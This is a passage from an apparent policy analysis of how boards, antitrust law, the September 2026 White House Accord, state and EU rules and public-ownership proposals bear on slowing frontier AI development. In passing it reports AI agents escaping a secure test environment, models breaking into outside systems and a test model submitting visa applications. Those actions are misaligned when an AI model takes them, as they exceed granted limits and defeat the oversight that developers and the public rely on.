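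- **September 15:** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs say Amodei made an offer and the others accepted it. They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. If a court accepts this argument, labs will have a reason not to ask publicly whether their safety talks are legal.

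The case has weaknesses. Agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do what it recommends, and Hassabis said the details were still open. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest a real agreement, not just similar behavior. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most, but labs can work together on safety without agreeing on a speed. To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. That would have been easier if the slowdown had worked, but it will be difficult if the companies' models kept improving as quickly as before.

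No ruling was publicly known by early December. Federal courts often take many months to decide whether a case like this can proceed, so boards may have to decide on pacing long before they learn what the law allows.

### What an exemption would allow

Congress could remove much of this risk with an antitrust exemption, a law that lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. On July 23 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), AI companies could share information and coordinate their defenses against

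- the theft, distillation or misuse of American models by foreign adversaries
- cyberattacks on frontier systems
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats that AI makes possible
- loss of control over advanced AI.

The bill would keep price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts illegal. Google supports it, as do the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which seldom back the same bills. The senators presented it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, and their summary does not mention delaying models. Labs might argue that a joint pause counts as "coordinating responses" to a loss of control, but they could not be sure a court would agree.

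*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a related House of Representatives proposal drafted in June, would create an exemption for companies that coordinate to reduce serious AI risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, testing or release of AI. The companies would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission beforehand. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk.

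Under Latta's text, OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards could approve an agreement to limit automated AI research until both companies met a certain security standard. But the exemption would not require any lab to join the agreement or penalize one that left. In the two-lab example, A would still score 4 by racing while B slowed down, and only 3 by slowing down too. To keep the agreement stable, the labs would still need evaluators to detect cheating and some penalty for it.

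The protection would also depend on the government of the day. The companies would lose this protection if the Attorney General or the commission decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Anthropic's directors might hesitate to rely on it because the Pentagon has designated their company a supply-chain risk.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when the Buist plaintiffs sued. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports an exemption so that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on security risks.

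Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge their plans. A letter could arrive much sooner than a law, but it would not stop consumers from suing.

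### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies being regulated. He was right that antitrust law does not prevent a lab from slowing down alone. But two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait, and the Buist plaintiffs are now using his statement against the company. Sacks had also spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so it is unclear whether he wanted the labs to accept his dare.

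Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do not reject safety talks between labs, and they discuss how to structure such talks until Washington provides real leadership. Latta's text gives their suspicion some support because it would exempt the companies' notices to the government from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that competing labs had agreed to hold back a product. But companies planning an ordinary cartel would be unlikely to describe it to the Attorney General in advance.

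Karpf, who studies politics and technology, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere. He objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the leader's position. But only a slowdown that includes the leader can delay the frontier, so the proposal isn't wrong just because Anthropic would benefit.

Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed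 to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and require independent audits. A public authority could make every American lab comply, but it would need experts who understand systems that change every few months, and most of those experts work for the labs.

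*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a compromise based on FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers must join. FINRA writes and enforces the industry's rules, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can overrule it. Congress would require every large AI lab to join a similar body, built out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each lab would have a seat on the new body's board, alongside independent directors approved by a new supervising agency.

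If a lab's new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the lab would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If the lab released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine. Small changes to the tests could take effect at once, while larger rules would take months. Because Congress had created the system, the labs could agree on standards without breaking antitrust law.

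This would do more than an exemption, since labs would have to join and would face a penalty for cheating. It would reduce *c*, the payoff from racing past a cautious rival. But Karpf's worry still applies, because the labs would help write their own rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas the AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. But Thomas argues that so few companies would be easier to watch.

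### What had changed by December

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

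Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had therefore taken the same voluntary step about two months later. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies had also agreed to outside auditors in the White House Accord of September 29. Admitting evaluators, like publishing a safety framework, also requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model.

METR's work at Anthropic only partly supports Karpf. METR publicly disputed the company's evidence about automated research, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic kept much of METR's most informative October evidence from the public. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Neither lab has publicly promised to pause if the other's model fails a test, and such a promise would bring back the antitrust risk.

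Lehane had confirmed talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but by early December the labs had announced no common limit on the speed of development, and their releases had not slowed noticeably. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 on November 9. The gap between releases fell from 84 days to 69. OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra was nearly ready, and by November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. These dates are weak evidence about the effect of Amodei's essay, because the labs must have done much of the work on these models before he published it, and a version number does not show how large an improvement is.

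The evidence about research is more direct. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, partly because of its overall rate of progress. This suggests that the company was speeding up.

Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing some training for a second time, after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend. Like the first pause, this was a response to an accident at OpenAI, and there is no sign that rivals joined it.

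Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model in its own research is closer to what Amodei meant by pacing. Fourteen days is about a fifth of the time between Anthropic's last two releases, but the plan will slow research by much less than a fifth because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

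## The White House Accord: the same board duties at six companies

By December 2026 the leading labs had not agreed on a common limit to the pace of AI development, but six companies had promised to oversee their models in the same way. On September 29 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Each company is supposed to have a board committee with the same duties. A director who fears that caution will make her lab fall behind can now at least point out that her rivals' boards face the same demand.

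### Four layers of control

The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into systems
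2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors.

The committee has to oversee the internal and external auditors and the people who run the controls, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. Those reports could be the most useful part because, unlike most of the directors' other sources, an outside auditor doesn't work for the chief executive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had a safety committee by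 then, so a committee doesn't guarantee that warnings get past management.

The committee's duties don't include approving releases, stopping training runs or publishing what the auditors find. Directors could argue that they must hold the model back to ensure a problem is fixed, but management could answer that it will fix the problem after launch.

The committee described in the accord has less power than OpenAI's existing Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. But OpenAI's committee belongs to its nonprofit, so OpenAI will have to decide whether it fits the accord's description. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. The change may be greatest at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, whose directors have no known public-interest duty, although the founders who control those companies could replace directors whose committee obstructed them.

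Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. She also quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under that principle, each of the six boards has the same duty to its own company, and none is responsible for the combined risk.

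### The December timetable

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
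| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Only the promise about boards is an aim. Even if all six committees meet on time, they may have little to review. The auditors may have been working for only a month, they have no deadline, and the minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting. A first meeting could still be worthwhile if the directors used it to decide what the auditors may see and how quickly they must report a serious problem.

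### Who would enforce it?

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements and reportedly names no penalty or enforcer. The companies accepted that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has started to act a little like a supervisor. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October and told labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The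 administration also made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June, which showed that it can find other powers to use. A board might therefore keep the promise out of fear of the government. But Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, said in August that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, and the company's directors may wonder whether he would judge them by the accord alone.

Shareholders could also enforce the board's duty in court. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular system for hearing about it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so directors there who never convened the committee, or who ignored an auditor's warning, might face a similar claim. The shareholder would have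 to show bad faith, which is difficult, and the suit would normally come after the damage.

### What changes when six boards promise the same thing

A common duty helps most when several labs have the same flaw, which is realistic, since models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into outside systems during tests in 2026. Suppose auditors find such a flaw at all six companies, and fixing it means three months without progress on new models. The leading lab is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab, which keeps working at its normal speed.

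| Who stops to fix the flaw | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 1 month | 2 months behind its American rival |
| Every American lab except the second-placed one | 1 month | 2 months behind that lab |
| Every American lab | 3 months | 1 month ahead of its American rival, 4 months ahead of China |

A single American holdout close to the frontier undoes nearly all the benefit, but the Chinese lab's absence makes no difference here. Foreign labs would start to matter if the fix took longer than seven months. Their omission from the accord is therefore a smaller defect for short delays than people often suppose, though it would be a serious one for the extra year or two of research that Dario Amodei wants. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests that this omission won't be fixed soon.

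The missing American companies could matter more. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both had joined a similar nonbinding pledge that the White House announced in July 2023 (described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*). Neither is known to be close behind the leader, but the table shows why it would be a problem if one were.

The larger difficulty is that the six companies have promised to follow the same procedure but not to meet the same standard. Each hires its own auditor and adopts its own minimum standards. The lab with the most demanding auditor will find the most problems, spend the most on fixing them and lose the most time, so a company with a careful board can still fall behind one that has lower standards but did everything the accord requires. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring takes extra computing power. OpenAI's committee might insist on keeping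 it, while another company's committee approves monitoring that takes much less.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could narrow the difference. A shared rule that every lab must stop an agent within an hour of a serious alarm, for instance, would help a great deal. But the accord has no legal force, so it cannot protect them from antitrust claims if their standards start to look like an agreement to delay products.

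The accord does not limit the pace of development. It neither caps computing power nor restricts using AI to build better AI, which Amodei had given 17 days earlier as his main reason for slowing down. Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself. The accord will cause delays only if a committee takes its duty to get problems fixed more seriously than the text requires.

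### A federal review that labs can decline

Trump had already ordered a voluntary review of the models themselves in June. Labs could show security agencies their most capable hacking models 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the agencies got no authority to approve or block a launch. The big labs agreed to the details in August, but the administration did not plan to publish them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Directors of a lab outside that agreement would have trouble finding out what the government expected.

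On the day the executives signed the accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Mandatory review would slow the industry only if it did more than delay each release by a fixed period. If labs must only submit a model and wait 30 days, every release comes 30 days later, but the interval between releases stays the same. Labs can also keep using the model internally while they wait, including for research on its successor. If a model must pass the review, the government can hold it back at any American lab until the lab fixes the fault, and no competitor can exploit the delay by releasing a model with the same fault. To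 affect the pace of research, the review would also have to cover training or internal use.

Even the weaker version would have let a public-interest director vote for a month of extra testing without having to show that customers would wait, because every rival would be waiting too.

### State and European law

Some binding rules exist. They differ in how much they require of a company's leaders, and most give no official the power to stop a model.

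| Rule | What it demands of leadership | Can officials hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow the company's published safety framework; send employees' anonymous safety reports to directors every quarter | No, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow a published framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No, but fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
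| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Under the code, give oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another independent body | Yes, in the EU market |

SB 53, which became law exactly a year before the accord, requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a particular director, the company need not show it to that director. Unlike the accord, SB 53 gives boards a way to learn of dangers without relying on the chief executive, because the information comes from ordinary employees and the company has a legal duty to pass it on.

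The law is much weaker at delaying models. A company must publish certain information before it releases a new frontier model, but it doesn't need permission. If it releases a model that its own framework forbids, the state could fine it. In the earlier example, delaying a model for three months cost $5 billion in sales, 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. The company's directors could also loosen the framework before the release, as long as the company published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

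The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further, prohibiting developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have blocked a model's deployment at any large lab doing business in the state. Labs that complied would not have lost ground to careless rivals, because the same prohibition would have applied to them. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

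European law is the strongest of the three. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The law also applies to foreign developers, including Chinese ones, that put models on the European market.

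The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures that can include keeping it off the market. Unlike the accord, the code therefore ties board oversight to a decision whether to proceed, though each company still defines acceptable risk for itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused in 2025, but a year later it promised the White House a committee much like the one the code describes, presumably because no regulator enforces the accord.

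Even the Commission can stop a model only in Europe. The developer could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one. The Act mostly exempts research before a model reaches the market, although under the code companies should manage risks during development too. A lab would lose many customers if its model were banned in Europe, but its progress might not slow at all.

### One court order for five developers

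On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which no legislature had done. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

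If they won, a single order would bind all five developers at once, so no board would have to go first. Because the developers would not be making an agreement with one another, the order would also avoid the antitrust risk of a voluntary pact. Such an order is probably the most direct answer to the single-firm argument, at least within the United States.

The nonprofits are unlikely to get that far. California's unfair competition law allows a private party to sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the California Medical Association, that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted resources to fight the practice. If a nonprofit met the test, a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and supervise research that few people outside the labs understand. Courts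 usually leave such large decisions to legislatures. The suit would also leave Chinese labs free to continue, which matters much more for an indefinite halt than for the three-month fix in the table.

Four of the five defendants are now being sued both by the consumers in *Buist*, for allegedly agreeing to slow down, and by the nonprofits, for refusing to stop. A director can't remove both risks by choosing a speed, but she can reduce them by keeping good records of why her own lab decided as it did, without reference to any understanding with competitors.

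If plaintiffs can use companies' frank warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence, lawyers will advise companies to issue fewer of them. Regulators and other labs' directors would then know less about the risks.

### Would rules make boards matter?

One view is that boards matter little until binding rules exist, and most of the record from 2026 supports it. Directors are not known to have made any of that year's main decisions to hold back, and the accord gives them duties but no power over their competitors. On this view, time spent designing board committees would be better spent getting something like New York's original prohibition enacted. The six new committees also have a political drawback if officials can point to them whenever somebody proposes a law.

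The opposite view is that the rules won't work unless boards make them work. SB 53 requires a developer to send the state a summary of its internal risks every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The official who receives the summary has to rely largely on what the company chose to test and write down. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would first have to discover that a statement was false. Directors can question the staff who wrote the summary, and under the accord they should also hear from the auditors.

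Inspectors are also absent most of the time. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in came 24 days after its decision to let suspicious agent activity continue, so the whole episode could easily have begun and ended between two quarterly summaries. SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but these reports come after something has gone wrong.

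This argument needs correcting because directors are also absent most of the time. A committee that meets four times a year is no quicker than a quarterly inspection, and the accord's signatories have said only that they will aim to meet once by the end of January. A board can still decide in advance who must stop an experiment between meetings, on what evidence, and who may restart it. OpenAI's rule giving staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false works this way, although management appears to have written it. If a committee had adopted the rule, executives could not quietly relax it before a launch.

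The first view is clearly right about the pace of the industry. A well-run committee at each of six companies would probably prevent some accidents, but it would not make the six slow down together, and neither would any existing American law. The second view is a good reason to care how boards work once a law binds everyone, and legislators can use it to decide what to put in that law.

Accounting offers a precedent. After the frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and supervising a listed company's auditor. Before that, executives had often chosen the auditor that checked their figures. Under the December timetable, each AI company will hire a safety auditor by the end of the year, but the published commitments don't specify whether its directors or its chief executive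 will choose the auditor.

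## Proposals to put public directors on every lab's board

The White House accord gives six boards similar duties but lets each company keep choosing its own directors. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would instead give the American public a share of every leading US lab. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of each company and put directors on its board. Sam Altman has suggested a 5% stake, which might give the public no say in how the labs are run. An owner with directors at every lab could slow them all, so no board would have to fear that its caution would only help an American rival.

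### Half the stock or a twentieth

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in stock. Each company would issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the fund, which would then own half the company. If the company later issued more stock, the fund would get an equal amount.

The fund would receive half of every class of stock, including shares with extra votes. A founder who had 60% of the votes would keep 30%, and the fund would have 50%. At a company with many small shareholders, some of whom never vote, 50% would probably be enough to elect the whole board.

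Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each board. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own stock in the companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would block decisions that hurt the public, and that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

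The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit, so they would have better legal protection than Anthropic's directors. But the bill doesn't rank the goals, so it is less clear than OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues.

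The bill would also make Google, Meta and SpaceX separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not share directors with any organization that is not an AI company. Read literally, this rule would end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its corporation.

Altman met Sanders that month and told him he couldn't support 50% but liked the general idea, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's own version became public two weeks after the bill. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that he had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI if Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta agreed to give a similar share. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. Tom's Hardware put the value of OpenAI's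 5% at about $42.6 billion.

| | Sanders's bill | Altman's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of each company | 50% | 5% |
| Companies | AI businesses with more than $200 million in yearly receipts | The leading US labs |
| Votes and board seats | Both | None mentioned |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed | No deal announced |

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel suggests that Altman's version might bring little influence. When the government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the government would get no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters.

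Neither proposal is close to being adopted. BillTrack50 lists only one sponsor for the bill, which went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

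Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks about Altman's idea as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. In early July, Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

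### Why an owner of every lab might slow them all

When one lab takes a customer from another, somebody who owns equal shares of both gains nothing. Such an owner cares about the two labs' combined results. In the two-lab example from the beginning, a lab scored 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it scored 4 and the other got 0. The combined scores are:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
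|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 6 | 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4 | 2 |

The owner does better if A slows down, whatever B does. If B is racing, for example, A loses 1 by slowing down but B gains 3. The same holds for B slowing down, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears, even if the owner cares only about money.

An owner with part of the stock shares control with people who may own only one lab. Suppose A's managers count each point B scores as worth *w* of their own. If B slows, A's managers get 3 + 3*w* by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, they get 4*w* by slowing and 1 + *w* by racing. Slowing is better in both cases if *w* is above one third.

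How large would *w* be? In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop assume that managers weigh their shareholders' interests according to how much control each one has. Suppose the government owns a share *s* of both labs, each lab has one other shareholder with no stake in the rival, and control matches ownership. The government then has a share *s* of the control over A and of each lab's profits, while the other owner has 1 − *s* of both at A alone. The weight is

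*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

With Sanders's 50% government stake in each lab, *w* is one half, which is enough to make both labs slow down. With Altman's 5%, *w* is about 0.3%, which would change nothing. The government would need about 41% of each lab for *w* to reach one third.

This result depends heavily on who owns the remaining shares. If thousands of tiny shareholders own them, the same formula gives even a 5% owner nearly complete influence, which is hard to believe. The leading labs have powerful founders or other controlling bodies, so the first result is closer to their situation.

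The example also leaves out growth in the AI market. If faster progress brings in many new customers, an owner of every lab profits too. Such an owner has no motive to make one lab beat the others, but still has a reason to want a valuable product built sooner.

### The dispute over common ownership

Economists have looked for this effect in ordinary industries because a few fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, hold large stakes in many competing companies. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, started most of the debate. They compared American air routes over time and found that fares rose where the airlines' owners overlapped more. They estimated that common ownership raised fares on the average route by 3% to 7%. To check that rising fares weren't attracting the investors, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival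 fund manager, which changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to any particular route.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the evidence. The measure of overlap combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of a route, and they found that its link to fares came from the market shares, not from ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximizing their own profits than with companies looking after shared owners.

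Part of the doubt concerns how a fund with a 5% or 7% stake could influence the price of a flight from Denver to Dallas. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz proposed an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023). They found that managers' pay depended less on their own company's performance where owners overlapped more. Managers with less to gain from competing may compete less without being told to.

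The skeptics' criticism weakens Altman's version much more than Sanders's, because an owner with half the votes and its own directors can influence a company directly. Still, studies of airlines and cereal makers are a weak guide to a technology race, since they mostly measure prices and provide little evidence about the speed of research. A public fund might also behave quite differently from BlackRock.

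### The clause that could prevent a joint slowdown

A provision in Sanders's bill could stop the fund from using its main advantage. It bars the commission from using its voting or governance rights at two competing AI companies in a way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The clause is presumably meant to stop the fund from running the industry as a cartel and raising prices. But the release date of a lab's next model is also competitive conduct, and the pace of its research may be too.

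The commission could argue that it had decided about each lab separately. It could vote for a delay at OpenAI for reasons specific to OpenAI, and do the same at Anthropic a week later. The combined scores give this argument some support, because the owner prefers a slower A even if B races. However, under the phrase "has the effect", an opponent could ignore the commission's reasons and point to the result. A vote requiring each lab to protect its model weights from theft before training a stronger model would be easier to defend than a vote for a common speed limit, even if both caused the same delay.

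If Congress wants public owners to slow the industry, it should list the safety measures that are exempt from this clause. Otherwise, the fund's directors might have to treat each lab as if the fund had no stake in the others. They would then face the same uncertainty about rivals as directors on any other board.

### Could one person sit on two boards?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, generally prohibits anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if both are above a certain size, which the leading labs far exceed. This is an obstacle to appointing the same person to several labs' boards, which might seem the easiest way to use common ownership. The law makes exceptions when the companies' competing sales are very small. The government doesn't have to show that the shared director caused harm, and good intentions are no defense.

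Antitrust cases over directors shared by competing companies usually end with a resignation. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating his seats on both companies' boards. The two companies had begun to compete in phones.

The Sanders bill has no exemption from section 8, so the commission would need a different person at each competing lab. Even this arrangement can be a problem for a private investor, because the antitrust agencies argue that a firm which sends different representatives to two competing boards is itself the "person" serving on both. They would have trouble applying this theory to the government. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was part of the government and therefore could not be sued as a person under the antitrust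 laws. A court would probably treat a commission inside the Treasury the same way.

Section 8 would therefore apply to a nominee who sat on two labs' boards, but probably not to a government that placed a different nominee on each board. The labs would still be subject to the Sherman Act, so their managers could not legally use the public directors to arrange a slowdown.

Separate directors at every lab might still give the commission information about all the labs' unreleased models, which no lab's board has today. Together, the directors could work out which lab was ahead, by how much, and which had the weakest safeguards. The bill is unclear on whether they could pass confidential information to the commission. If they could, the commission would know whether a three-month delay at one lab would put another ahead.

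### Public seats at Fannie Mae

The United States has put public directors on the boards of competing private companies before. Fannie Mae, which Congress chartered to support home lending, buys mortgages from lenders and guarantees the securities it makes from them. In 2005 it belonged to private shareholders, but its charter let the president appoint five of its 18 directors. Its smaller competitor Freddie Mac had the same arrangement, but the Wall Street banks that were taking business from both companies did not.

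In June 2005 Fannie Mae's managers debated whether to follow those banks into riskier loans. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, describes the debate. Tom Lund, who ran the company's single-family mortgage business, presented "two stark choices". Fannie Mae could "stay the course", keeping its standards and losing business, or "meet the market where the market is".

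Fannie Mae estimated that its share of newly issued single-family mortgage securities had already fallen from 45% in 2003 to about 24% in 2005. The inquiry found that in 2005 and 2006 Wall Street turned a third more loans into securities than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac combined.

Lund recommended staying the course while the company developed the ability to handle riskier loans. This was partly because it was not yet equipped to do so. Over the next two years, the company bought and guaranteed many more of these loans. Daniel Mudd, the chief executive, later told the inquiry that a company that lost its relevance could not make money or serve its mission. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

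All five public director seats were vacant when this happened, so the episode doesn't show how public directors would have voted. The last appointees' terms had ended in May 2004, and President George W. Bush had not replaced them. The vacancies expose a practical weakness in Sanders's plan, which depends on presidents nominating commissioners. The bill gives a president 30 days to make each nomination after receiving a list, but the Senate has no deadline for confirming anyone.

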